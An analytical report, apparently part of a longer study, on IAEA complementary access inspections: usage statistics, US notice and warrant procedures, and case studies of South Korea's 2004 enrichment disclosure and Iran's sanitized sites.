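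The visits also took up only 282 of the Agency's approximately 13,100 days in the field in 2019, or 2 per cent. Doubling the number of visits would therefore add only about 2 per cent to field time, at least if the Agency attached them to existing trips. Preparing a visit also takes analysts' time, which these figures exclude. Still, a shortage of inspectors does not seem to be the main reason complementary access is uncommon.

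### How the Agency chooses

The Agency's staff analyse a state's possible routes to a weapon and use this to set technical objectives, such as detecting an undeclared plant that converts uranium ore into a form suitable for enrichment. They then choose measures that could meet each objective and decide how often to use them. The result is a state-level approach, which they turn into a programme for the year through an annual implementation plan.

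A hypothetical country has one research reactor, a uranium mine and a factory that makes high-strength tubes for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It could seek a weapon by diverting ore from the mine, then secretly converting it and enriching it in centrifuges. To check for diversion, the Agency could visit the mine and compare its output with its sales. It could look for small-scale conversion experiments in the laboratories around the reactor, where access at two hours' notice might be possible during an inspection. To detect secret centrifuges, it could compare the factory's declared production with export records from other countries. If the figures did not match and the government could not explain the difference, the Agency would have the inconsistency it needs to seek access to the factory.

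In this example, ordinary inspections would cover only the reactor and its fuel. The more of a route a government would keep secret, the less accounting checks can detect, so the IAEA relies on complementary access for undeclared steps.

By the end of 2019 the Agency had prepared state-level approaches, its newer method of selection, for 131 states with comprehensive agreements. These states held 97 per cent of the safeguarded nuclear material in all states with such agreements. By coincidence, 131 is also the number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, but the two groups are different. Of the states with a state-level approach, 27 had no Additional Protocol, so complementary access was not available there. Iran, Mexico, Morocco, Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had a protocol but no state-level approach yet. They accounted for 40 of the year's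 149 complementary access visits, and one of them had more visits than any other country.

The method was also still changing in 2019, when the IAEA began a two-year project to standardise how its staff analyse routes to a weapon and rank their objectives. Experts from 12 countries and the European Commission helped it estimate how long a state would need to build each kind of secret plant. The Agency tested numerical performance targets on seven states. It said it wanted more consistency and less risk of discrimination between states, which implies that analysts' individual judgement had played a considerable part until then.

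Governments that support the method have also asked to know more about it. In its response to the safeguards report for 2025, the European Union said it looked forward to additional information on these approaches as the Agency develops them. But a state that knew exactly how the Agency ranked its buildings could put secret work in the lowest-ranked one. The Agency already consults each government on how it will carry out the measures in the field, so a government can learn what kinds of visit to expect, even if it does not know the date or the building.

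The choice of location also depends on what states report, because their declarations under the protocol give analysts places to choose from. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023*, the Agency evaluates the state's own declarations, the results of the Agency's field work, and other material such as open sources and information from third parties.

Many states send their declarations late or not at all. In 2019 the Agency received 2,785 declarations, but 23 states with a protocol sent none, and 16 of these had never sent one. Another 18 sent theirs significantly late. Most of the 23 have almost no nuclear material. One exception is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has a research reactor. Inspectors carried out one inspection there in 2019 and did not use complementary access.

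The IAEA still has the right of access when a declaration is missing, but it is harder to target a visit well. Without a current site map, an inspector has no official description of a building to check against what is there.

### Restricted and late access

The Agency's published figures on access problems combine complementary access with inspections and design checks, and the Agency does not name most of the states concerned.

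In 2019 three states restricted access to areas inside declared facilities that the Agency considered relevant to safeguards. The national authorities had said these areas held no nuclear material, but without access the Agency could not verify that the facilities held no undeclared material. It resolved one of the three cases within the year and reported significant progress on the other two. Five more states failed to provide timely access, or the equipment or services that inspectors needed for planned work.

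The Agency applied safeguards in 183 states that year, but it did no field work in many of them and so had no occasion to discover a problem there. The eight states should therefore be compared with a number smaller than 183. The three restrictions are also of the kind that matters most for short-notice access, because the two-hour rule should give inspectors access to rooms that supposedly contain no nuclear material inside facilities they already visit.

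Other obstacles arise before inspectors set off. Around a tenth of states caused difficulties over visas in 2019, and about a fifth refused some of the inspectors the Agency proposed or were slow to accept them. The Agency said these problems complicated its travel plans and in some cases limited its ability to respond to changing needs.

A state can also withdraw its acceptance of inspectors. Iran did so for several experienced inspectors in 2023, and the IAEA said this "directly and seriously" affected its work, particularly at the enrichment plants. The IAEA has also had problems with equipment. In 2019 it had trouble getting 14 per cent of its shipments outside the European Union through customs, mainly in five states.

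States can take longer to answer the IAEA's questions than to let its inspectors in. In 2019, the IAEA had to make additional efforts with 21 states to get the clarification or support it needed to resolve its questions. When a visit depends on such a question, a slow reply delays the visit without breaching either notice period, so the delay would not count as late access.

A state can lose the Agency's broader conclusion after a prolonged lack of access, as Libya did for 2019. Inspectors made no visits of any kind to Libya in 2018 or 2019, and the Agency remained unable to verify what had become of nuclear material that Libya had declared at a location under its Additional Protocol. The Agency had previously drawn the broader conclusion for Libya, but for 2019 it could vouch only for the country's declared material.

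By contrast, the Agency kept the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2019, even though inspectors did not carry out a planned visit to a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. It considered all its other information on Ukraine, which had received seven complementary access visits and 39 inspections that year. The Agency therefore had far more other evidence to rely on than it had in Libya.

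## The hours between notice and arrival: the United States

A government with nothing to hide can still be late in admitting inspectors, because many of the places open to complementary access are privately owned and officials may have no power to enter them. Argentina raised this difficulty in 1996. The United States addressed it in a 2006 statute and 2008 Commerce Department regulations, which divide the 24 hours between the government, the owner and, if necessary, a judge. Inspectors made no complementary access visits in the United States in 2018 or 2019, so these rules are better evidence of what lawful entry requires than of how a contested visit would go.

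### Tuesday morning to Wednesday morning

Under the *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2017) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Commerce Department handles visits to private locations, such as a hypothetical Ohio company that makes parts for gas centrifuges. It does not handle visits to locations that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates, such as power reactors. Several other departments, including Energy and Defense, are responsible for their own locations.

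The company will probably hear of the IAEA's interest long before any notice, because the Agency normally asks for clarification before it seeks access to a factory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security passes the request to the company, which then has 15 calendar days to reply, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary Access* (2008).

Suppose the reply does not settle the matter. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday in Washington (3 p.m. in Vienna), the IAEA notifies the government that inspectors will arrive at the factory at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The Bureau must tell the company in writing as soon as possible. It faxes a notice that gives the purpose of the visit, the reason for choosing this location, the planned activities, the expected timing and the inspectors' names. The company must have a contact whom the Bureau can reach at any hour.

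If the fax arrives at 10 a.m., the company has until 2 p.m. to say whether it consents and whether it wants help from a government advance team. The team helps with logistics and preparation free of charge, but according to the regulations it may not be available at 24 hours' notice.

The company's most urgent task is to identify any technology covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export controls on military equipment and know-how. Inspectors may not see it without prior government authorisation. The company must also point out any national security information and will want to put away its own trade secrets.

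On Wednesday the inspectors arrive with a Host Team of American officials led by the Commerce Department. The company may brief them for up to an hour on safety rules, the factory layout and its proposed plan for the visit. If the briefing takes the whole hour, the inspectors start looking around at 10 a.m., 25 hours after the IAEA gave notice.

The leader of the Host Team consults the company and then decides which areas the inspectors may see. Pricing, personnel and patent records are normally off limits, and the inspectors need the team's consent to take away any document, photograph or sample. The team may not include anyone from the federal agencies for environmental protection, workplace safety or mine safety, presumably so that owners don't fear being fined for unrelated violations if they admit the IAEA.

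The protocol does not require inspectors to wait for escorts, but US regulations forbid any access without the Host Team. If the team were delayed, the company could not lawfully let the inspectors in, even though the protocol would entitle them to enter.

### If the company refuses

Under the U.S. Code's title *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the owner or operator may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". If the company refuses or has not answered by 2 p.m., the Bureau applies to a federal judge for an administrative warrant, which authorises an inspection rather than a criminal search. The judge normally hears only from the government, which saves time.

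The government must submit an affidavit. Much of it is formal, such as the statement that the protocol is in force, and officials could draft those parts while they wait for the company's answer. But the affidavit must also list the areas, items and documents to be searched, and justify the choice of location. The government can show probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that the information reported about the location is wrong or incomplete and that evidence of this will be found there. Or it can show that it chose the location under a general plan with specific, neutral criteria.

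This is a higher standard than the IAEA has to meet, because the Agency needs only a question or an inconsistency to request access to a factory. An unexplained gap between two export figures would be enough, but a judge might not regard it as probable cause. A visit prompted by doubts about one company would also be hard to fit into a neutral plan. The United States could therefore be obliged to give the IAEA access that its own courts had no clear ground to order.

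If the affidavit meets the standard, the statute requires the judge to issue the warrant "promptly" but sets no deadline. In the Ohio example, a court that closes at 5 p.m. would have three hours on Tuesday to act on the application. If the IAEA had sent its notice four hours later, the company's deadline to answer would have been 6 p.m., and the government would have had to find a judge in the evening or wait until morning.

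If the warrant is still missing at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the inspectors have to wait, because the statute and the Commerce regulations still require consent or a warrant after the 24 hours run out. Commerce may try to satisfy the inspectors by other means, or with access to an adjacent location. The protocol allows such substitutes at a factory if the state is "unable" to provide access, and a missing warrant is a stronger reason than most. It allows none for a uranium mine, so the United States would be in breach until the warrant arrived. The visit could then begin that evening, because the regulations do not bar access outside business hours.

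Anyone who wilfully refuses or impedes an authorised visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation. Owners may lawfully withhold consent, so the penalty presumably applies only once there is a warrant. The penalty would deter few large companies with something serious to hide.

When the protocol requires access at two hours' notice or less, the law lets the government enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches allows. Congress evidently saw that nobody could get a warrant in two hours. An owner could still challenge a particular entry in court.

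### Secrets the inspectors never come near

The American protocol contains the full model text and adds two rights that states without nuclear weapons do not have. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) explains how these rights differ from ordinary managed access.

| Right | Who has it | What it protects | Effect on a visit |
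|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access under Article 7 | Every state that accepts the model text | Commercial secrets, safety, physical security and knowledge useful for making weapons | Inspectors enter, within limits |
| Managed access under Article 1.c of the American protocol | The United States | Activities of direct national security significance, and related places and information | Inspectors enter, within limits that can be stricter |
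| National security exclusion under Article 1.b of the American protocol | The United States | The same | The United States leaves the place off its declaration or refuses access |

Unlike managed access, the exclusion prevents a visit. Linton Brooks, who then headed the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, told the committee that the United States could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation", and that the IAEA had no right to challenge it. He also promised restraint, saying it was "not a national inconvenience exemption".

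Congress then removed some of the government's discretion. The U.S. Code bars the government from declaring, or opening to inspection, any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. Before adding any other place to the declaration, the government must certify to Congress that every agency with a security interest there has examined it. The Code also requires new assessments of the risk to secrets at least every five years. Officials therefore do much of the work of protecting military secrets months or years before a notice arrives, leaving less for the last 24 hours.

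In 1998 the United States and the IAEA agreed on a list of possible measures for managed access on national security grounds. Officials may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a location. At a laboratory that does both civilian and military work, these measures could let inspectors see the civilian work without learning about the military work.

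### A protocol meant as an example

Such a broad exclusion would defeat the purpose of the protocol in a state without nuclear weapons, because the government could exclude any building without explanation and would use this to hide a bomb programme. It does not do so in the United States because, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee put it, the country will have undeclared nuclear material, and the IAEA "knows and accepts" this.

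The United States accepted the Additional Protocol mainly to persuade other countries to accept it. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson had promised to put American civilian plants under the same safeguards as those of other countries, so that Germany and Japan would not fear that inspections would put them at a commercial disadvantage. During the protocol's negotiation, many states without nuclear weapons asked for a similar gesture. The committee believed that the American signature in 1998 had influenced many of their early decisions to join.

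The American government has also told the Agency that it expects any request for access to help verify states without nuclear weapons. American law similarly forbids environmental sampling unless the President determines, among other things, that the particular use is necessary to improve the detection of undeclared activities in a state without nuclear weapons. Congress specified that "setting a good example of cooperation" does not meet this requirement, although setting an example was the main reason for having an American protocol.

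A late warrant in Ohio would therefore do little harm to the search for secret weapons programmes. The greater risk is that another government wanting three more days would point out that the United States also makes inspectors wait for a judge.

### What other countries found difficult

The best evidence from countries where the visits do serve to detect secret programmes is a survey by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Rockwood, 2018) reports the answers of 20 states and EURATOM, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority. The states took part voluntarily, so the answers probably overrepresent cooperative governments. The states' safeguards officials completed the questionnaire, so the answers describe the burden on operators only second-hand.

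Most of the burden came before the first visit. Sixteen of the 20 states had to change their laws or regulations because of the protocol, which took some a few months and others several years. EURATOM spent about €3 million on preparation. Eleven states hired no extra staff, six did, and three hired people partly for other reasons. The largest increase that any state attributed to the protocol was four people. Fourteen states trained their operators, often cheaply. One trained some 160 people in sessions for places with small quantities of nuclear material, and each session cost about €2,500.

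Five states reported no difficulties with complementary access, but others had trouble reaching remote locations within 24 hours or arranging radiation protection there in time. One solved this by letting a local official, such as a sheriff, escort the inspectors. Another used its emergency system to alert the operator and get its own inspector there. In one country, a request arrived on a day when the responsible ministry was closed. A state with a large nuclear industry said that two-hour visits in particular depended on a working domestic chain of communication.

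The survey also indicates how often each notice period was used, which the IAEA's yearly figures do not show. EURATOM reported that 86 per cent of complementary access visits in the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states were to sites, and that 17 per cent of those site visits took place at two hours' notice. This implies that about one in seven of all visits used the shorter period. Other participants' answers also suggested that a large majority of visits were made at 24 hours' notice. The Agency thus seems to have made little use of two-hour notice, its strongest right, at least in countries it had little reason to suspect.

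In return for wider access, many states received fewer inspections. After the IAEA draws the broader conclusion, it can introduce "integrated safeguards", which allow it to inspect declared plants less often. Thirteen of the 15 participating states under this system reported fewer routine visits, with reductions from just under 10 per cent to almost 70 per cent, though one state attributed its decrease partly to a decline in its nuclear activities. These reductions help to explain why operators tolerate short notice. Most states received between one and four complementary access requests a year, and one official said the visits were not very burdensome "if there is nothing to hide".

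### The same hours can hide evidence

Officials trying to enter lawfully and protect secrets would want the full 24 hours, but so would a company trying to remove evidence. The American notice tells the company why the inspectors are coming and what they plan to do. The company must then check its premises for sensitive items, with or without officials present. The Commerce Department's access rules do not require it to leave its equipment in place. This matters little in the United States, but a state without nuclear weapons that copied the procedure would give a dishonest company almost a full day to remove evidence, on top of the 15 days for answering the original question.

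Defenders of managed access reply that it is not allowed to defeat the purpose of a visit. The American regulations follow this principle by requiring the Host Team to make every reasonable effort to find an alternative if covers and other restrictions prevent inspectors from achieving their aims.

Suppose that a company in a state without nuclear weapons winds carbon fibre into tubes for aircraft. The IAEA suspects that it has also made centrifuge rotors, which are tubes of a particular diameter. By the time the inspectors arrive, the company has put a sheet over one of its winding machines, saying that the design belongs to a customer. The inspectors need to see only the mandrel, the cylinder around which the machine winds the fibre, because its diameter determines the tube's. The company could uncover just that part, or let a single inspector measure it. If it refuses every alternative,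 the inspectors know exactly what they have not seen, and the Agency's question remains open. The reply works well here because the inspectors can see that the decisive object is covered.

It works much less well if the company takes the mandrel off site overnight and fits a wider one. The company can then leave the machine uncovered and let the inspectors measure anything they like. The managed-access rules govern what the company may conceal during the visit, so they do not cover a swap made the night before. The inspectors can still check production and shipping records, which may show more fibre than the declared tubes could have used. Swipe samples would probably not help, since a factory that only makes tubes may never have handled uranium.

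States can shorten the time that honest operators need to prepare. One participant in the survey made access a condition of its permits, which should avoid a last-minute argument over consent. Another, with a sensitive enrichment plant, agreed with the IAEA that each visit would begin with a discussion of the route and the order of activities, so that the operator could protect its secrets during the visit. The United States can also negotiate arrangements for a particular location in advance, but the owner can still refuse consent when the inspectors arrive. These measures make shorter notice practical for an honest operator, but they leave a dishonest one less time only if the IAEA also gives shorter notice. Outside a nuclear site, the protocol requires at least 24 hours.

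## South Korea in 2004: disclosure before the inspectors came

A right of access can change behaviour before the IAEA sends any notice, because people who expect inspectors to find hidden work may stop it or disclose it. On 23 August 2004, six months after South Korea's Additional Protocol entered into force, the government told the Agency that scientists at a state laboratory had secretly enriched uranium in 2000. The government had not yet let inspectors take samples there. In November the Agency's Board of Governors concluded that events in South Korea showed "the utility of the Additional Protocol" (IAEA, 2004).

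The Board did not say which part of the protocol had been useful. The protocol gave inspectors wider access, but it also required South Korea to file a much fuller declaration. The Agency had also been asking about the laboratory since 2002. The best source for the sequence of events is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the Director General's 11 November report to the Board.

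### What the scientists had done

The laboratory belonged to the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon, which was developing lasers to separate the isotopes of non-nuclear elements such as gadolinium. Operators vaporise a metal and tune the lasers to give an electric charge only to the atoms of one isotope, which an electric field then draws onto collector plates. Between January and May 2000, KAERI scientists tried the method on 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal. They obtained 200 milligrams of product with an average of 10.2 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with 0.7 per cent in nature. Some of the product reached 77 per cent, an enrichment level high enough in theory for a weapon.

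The product contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as a rule of thumb for one bomb. David Albright, a former IAEA inspector, still concluded from the high enrichment that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons" (quoted in Global Issues, *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard*, 2009). Kang, Suzuki and Hayes (2004), in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, saw no sign that the government intended this and pointed out that a weapons programme would have needed much larger equipment. Small experiments can teach scientists how to build a larger plant, so the size of the equipment does not establish what they intended.

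The laser work was one of four undeclared activities that South Korea acknowledged in 2004.

| Undeclared activity | Amount | When South Korea acknowledged it | What had drawn the IAEA's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment, 1979–81 | 700 g of uranium oxide, enriched only to 0.72% | 21 October 2004 | Published information |
| Plutonium separation in Seoul, 1982 | 2.5 kg of irradiated uranium containing about 0.7 g of plutonium | 31 March 2004 | Particles in environmental samples |
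| Production of uranium metal, 1980s | About 154 kg | During inspections from August 2004 | The search for the source of the uranium in the laser experiments |
| Laser enrichment in Daejeon, 2000 | 3.5 kg of metal, yielding 200 mg of enriched uranium | 23 August 2004 | Doubts about the laser centre, but no samples |

The plutonium experiment took place at a research reactor that IAEA inspectors already visited. In 1981 KAERI irradiated a small bundle of fuel pins there for 82 days, which turned some of the uranium into plutonium. The following spring, scientists dissolved the bundle in a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material, and tried to extract the plutonium. South Korea's inventory of 31 May 1982 still listed the bundle as in the reactor. In 1983 the government reported it as discarded and never irradiated.

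### Two refusals and a visit without samples

In November 1997, samples from the hot cell revealed two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The Agency had only recently begun sampling hot cells and treated the result with caution. It raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999, but the government did not acknowledge any plutonium work. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the Agency asked for an explanation that December. South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004.

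The Agency asked to visit KAERI's laser centre on 10 December 2002 and again on 1 April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. A South Korean embassy official told Kerr (*IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*) that the government had no obligation to allow such inspections before it ratified the protocol. The Director General's report supports this, since it describes both requests as a "transparency measure", meaning a voluntary one. *S. Korea Nuclear Project Detailed* (Linzer, 2004) quotes a diplomat who said that South Korea had also refused a regular inspection in 2001. That would have been more serious, but the Director General's report does not mention it.

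Inspectors visited the centre in March 2004, once the protocol was in force. South Korea did not let them take environmental samples, saying that this had to wait until it had submitted its first declaration. It also repeated that its laser programme had used no nuclear material. South Korea had some grounds for the delay, since the declaration sets the boundaries of a state's sites. But the Agency plainly had a question about the centre, and that was sufficient grounds to seek samples there.

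The March visit did not reveal the enrichment work. KAERI had already dismantled the apparatus, so inspectors could walk through the centre without seeing it. According to Kang and colleagues, the institute told the science ministry about the experiments in late June. The ministry informed the IAEA in August, when it submitted the declaration.

The prospect of access does not appear to have deterred the work. South Korea signed the protocol in June 1999, and the IAEA began asking about plutonium that December. KAERI ran its first uranium enrichment experiment the next month. The scientists may have expected, correctly, that inspectors would not gain wider access for years, or they may not have thought about inspectors at all. The experiments stopped in May 2000, but nothing suggests that the coming protocol was the reason.

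### What the inspectors could confirm

The IAEA sent a seven-member team within a week of the disclosure and two more missions by early November. The inspectors interviewed scientists, took samples and sealed the main parts of the dismantled equipment. They traced the uranium to a chemical plant in Ulsan, which had extracted it from imported phosphate ore. Samples of the enriched product confirmed the average enrichment of about 10 per cent, and the Agency's computer model of the equipment gave results consistent with South Korea's figures.

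The inspectors verified the 133 kilograms of uranium metal that remained, but they could not confirm how much the scientists had originally made because South Korea had dismantled the laboratories in 1994. Uranium that South Korea attributed to a former coal mine in Goesan turned out to be depleted, with less uranium-235 than natural ore. Sample analysis showed that the plutonium experiment could not have taken place after 1982, but South Korean officials said that no operating records had survived.

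The Board expressed "serious concern" in November 2004 but did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved*, the investigation continued until the IAEA's safeguards findings for 2007, in which the agency reported no indication of undeclared material or activities.

### Why South Korea disclosed the laser work

Kang and colleagues write that KAERI had worried about keeping the experiments secret once the protocol was in force. A diplomat told the *International Herald Tribune* that the South Koreans realised "there would be environmental samples taken, and the truth would be discovered" (quoted in Symonds, *South Korea admits to carrying out secret nuclear experiments*, 2004). Another diplomat gave a similar explanation in *S. Korean Experiments With Enriched Uranium Disclosed* (Los Angeles Times, 2004).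 But neither diplomat was speaking for South Korea, and Kang and colleagues do not name a source for KAERI's worry.

The timing is better evidence. South Korea had said that inspectors could take samples after it filed its declaration. If it had again denied using uranium, they could soon have tested the denial by sampling at the laser centre. Instead, it admitted the experiments in connection with that declaration.

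South Korea gave a more innocent explanation, saying it had discovered the experiments in June while preparing the declaration. Cheon's *Toward Greater Transparency in Non-Nuclear Policy* also treats the new reporting requirement as the trigger. The 1975 safeguards agreement already required South Korea to report enriched uranium, but the fuller declaration also covered research, which gave the ministry a reason to ask KAERI what had gone on in the laser centre.

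How much this explains depends on whether the government had been unaware of the experiments. They involved 14 scientists, and South Korea said that only KAERI's president had authorised them. A Vienna diplomat thought higher officials probably knew, citing the number of scientists, the expensive equipment and earlier attempts to deceive the Agency (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA*). Linzer refers to a discovery in February, not June. If the February date is right, the government already knew about the uranium in March, when it denied using any. But that date rests on a single sentence in a newspaper, and Kang and colleagues agree with the government that the discovery was in June.

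The omissions from the August declaration also suggest that the duty to report was not enough. The declaration left out some of the uranium metal production, which became known only through the inspectors' work, and the chemical enrichment, which South Korea acknowledged in October after the Agency asked about it. A government worried mainly about the laser centre would have disclosed the laser work first. Poor records could also explain the gaps, since the omitted activities were much older than the laser work.

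Traces the IAEA already held explain South Korea's plutonium admission far better than its laser disclosure. South Korea admitted the plutonium experiment only after a second set of samples confirmed the first, which inspectors had taken years before the protocol entered into force. They had no samples from the laser centre. In a magazine article quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Hayes Says ROK Cover-Up Demonstrated Importance of Inspections* (2004), Hayes, Kang and three co-authors say sampling "forced" disclosure of the enrichment work. For the laser experiments, only the expectation of sampling could have done this. The plutonium case probably strengthened that expectation, because KAERI had learned that particles could reveal an experiment 15 years later.

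There is little evidence for a political motive. Kazuhisa Ogawa, a military analyst in Tokyo, suggested that South Korea wanted to "shake up" the United States after Washington announced troop withdrawals (quoted in Brooke 2004, *History Of South Korea's Atom Bomb Program Discussed*). But South Korea had 180 days from 19 February to file its declaration, and this deadline accounts for the August date. The government also made its admission in confidence, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to send Washington a message. Cheon says the ministry went public on 2 September only after an American newsletter had leaked part of the admission, and according to Global Issues, South Korean officials pressed the IAEA's Director General to leave the enrichment out of his report to the Board.

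The most convincing explanation for the laser disclosure is therefore that South Korea expected inspectors to take samples. The duty to declare determined when the disclosure came, and may have brought the facts to the ministry's attention.

### Whether the length of notice mattered

The length of notice probably played no part in the decision to disclose. The Agency first asked to see the laser centre more than 20 months before South Korea disclosed the experiments. That gave KAERI hundreds of times more warning than even the protocol's 24-hour notice, and it had already taken the equipment apart. If KAERI had trusted sanitization, which means removing, cleaning or demolishing evidence before inspectors arrive, it could have used those months to prepare the laboratory and kept quiet. It confessed anyway, so it probably doubted that sanitization would work.

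An institute with such doubts would have had the same reason to confess under a one-week rule as under a two-hour rule. In 2004, South Korea could no longer refuse access indefinitely, and inspectors would soon be able to take samples. Both changes were necessary, since the March visit without samples had led only to another denial.

Shorter notice would have been more useful in early 2000, when the lasers were set up and uranium was in the chamber. Inspectors could have seen the experiment itself instead of reconstructing it from dismantled parts and the scientists' accounts. But South Korea's protocol was not yet in force, so inspectors had no complementary access, however long the notice.

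### Past experiments and active programmes

Disclosing the laser experiments was attractive to South Korea because it reduced the penalty without requiring the government to give up anything it still wanted. The experiments had ended four years earlier, the equipment had been dismantled, and the government could present them as the work of curious scientists. Discovery by inspectors would have been much more embarrassing, particularly while South Korea was trying to end North Korea's nuclear programme.

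A government actively building a weapon would lose the programme by disclosing it, so it might accept a considerable risk of discovery, delay ratification or move the work to an undeclared location. South Korea itself took almost five years to ratify the protocol after signing it. Its disclosure is good evidence that people expected inspectors to find traces of past work, but not that this expectation would have persuaded them to stop a programme they were determined to finish.

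## Iran from 2003: cleaned sites and what sampling still found

South Korean officials disclosed the laser experiments before inspectors could sample the laboratory. Iranian officials, who also faced sampling at several undeclared locations, denied any nuclear work there while workers refitted, demolished or scraped the sites. The IAEA eventually sampled five such locations and found man-made uranium particles at four.

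The IAEA's May 2025 assessment, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*, is the fullest account of the later cases. Its Chinese edition, *与伊朗伊斯兰共和国缔结的《不扩散核武器条约》相关保障协定* (2025), includes a table of when each place was sanitized and when inspectors got in.

The Agency had a right to complementary access for only part of this period. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the IAEA's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025).

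### Kalaye Electric

Iran made parts for gas centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. In early 2003 the Agency wanted to know whether Iran had also tested centrifuges there with uranium, which it would have had to declare. Iran denied doing so. It showed inspectors part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, but did not let them take samples.

Iran had not yet signed an additional protocol, so the Agency could only ask to take samples. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, called on Iran on 16 June to allow sampling. The Board took note of his appeal before the August report by the IAEA (2003). An Agency spokeswoman told RFE/RL that "we did get access" after Iran agreed in August, about five months after the first visit.

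By then the workshop had changed considerably. Iran said that it was turning a store into a laboratory. The samples nevertheless contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

The refit had failed to hide the tests, but the particles did not show how far Iran had got with enrichment. Iran said the highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The Agency traced some of the altered uranium found in Iran to imported components, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022).

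Iran could also withdraw access that depended on its consent. In September 2003 Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's ambassador to the Agency, announced that inspectors could no longer take environmental samples or visit non-nuclear sites. He said Iran had allowed both only to show good will, according to VOA's *Iranian Official Warns of Less Nuclear Cooperation From Tehran* (2003). Iran changed its position within months, signed the protocol on 18 December and began to apply it.

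### Lavisan-Shian

Lavisan-Shian, also in Tehran, housed a physics research centre from 1989 to 1998 and later an institute that worked for the defence ministry. Public sources first mentioned the site in May 2003. Between December 2003 and March 2004 Iran demolished every building and cleared the ground. The Board first heard about the site in June 2004, and inspectors entered on 28 June.

Iran let inspectors in within weeks of the question reaching the Board, but three months after the demolition had ended. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says that the clean-up was so thorough that no environmental sampling was possible, and that Iran refused access to the rubble it had removed. But inspectors did take samples, as Iran's *Explanatory Note* of 2022 points out. The note says the Agency found no contamination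 in the soil and plants it sampled. However, the Agency had warned in November 2004 that the razing would have made nuclear material very difficult to detect in the soil, so the negative result did little to clear the site.

The investigation resumed 15 years later, in 2019, when the Agency had indications that someone in Iran had drilled into a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003. It later identified the place as Lavisan-Shian, but did not ask to go back because it judged that a visit would have "no verification value" after the earlier levelling of the site (IAEA, *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, June 2020).

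Instead, inspectors searched for the disc in September 2020 and November 2021 at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, a declared site in Tehran that had once made similar discs. They could not find it, but could not rule out that someone had melted it down and recast it.

By 2025 the Agency had assessed that Iran used the metal to make small neutron sources that could serve as initiators in a bomb, built some of them into scaled-down implosion devices, and tested these devices at least twice, on 15 February and 3 July 2003. Because the demolition had defeated sampling at Lavisan-Shian, the Agency based this assessment on photographs, videos and analyses of the metal from other sources.

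The demolition began in the month Iran signed the protocol. At Varamin, another undeclared location, Iran demolished most of the buildings in early 2004. The prospect of wider access may therefore have led Iran to remove evidence, whereas in South Korea it led to disclosure. But Albright and colleagues say the organised weapons programme formally ended in 2003, so Iran may have wanted to close these places anyway.

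### Turquzabad

On 27 September 2018 the Israeli Prime Minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. The site was a warehouse yard full of shipping containers. The Agency began to monitor it with commercial satellite images but could not at first confirm the allegation, so it did not raise the matter with Iran.

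From early November the images showed scraping and landscaping at the site. In January 2019 the Agency asked Iran whether it had used or stored nuclear material there, and Iran said it had not. In February the Agency asked about the movement of containers since 2010. Inspectors entered on 22 February, 148 days after Netanyahu's speech.

Iran had started clearing the yard before the speech. The Agency dates the sanitization from July 2018, and satellite images show items leaving between mid-July and mid-August. Iran's first warning may have come in April 2018, when Israel announced that its agents had seized a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents.

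The inspectors still found many particles. Some were natural uranium whose composition suggested chemical conversion. Later analysis found slightly depleted uranium and low-enriched uranium, in some cases with as much as 18 per cent uranium-235. The contamination was so heavy and widespread that the Agency concluded that nuclear material had been at the site, in addition to any contaminated equipment.

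Iran offered several explanations. It first said the Turquzabad yard dealt in scrap metal and might have received a piece of equipment sold by a uranium plant at Bandar Abbas. The Agency found that the uranium-rich particles from the yard lacked key impurities common at that plant.

In March 2022 Iran suggested sabotage. The inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at one of the warehouses and asked whether the cameras had recorded the saboteurs. Iran replied that it had installed them only after 27 September 2018, but photographs, some from Iranian media, showed cameras there before that date. On 28 May 2025 Iran blamed a secret network of Iranians and foreigners and handed over official documents and two printed emails. The Agency answered that this was not enough to change its assessment.

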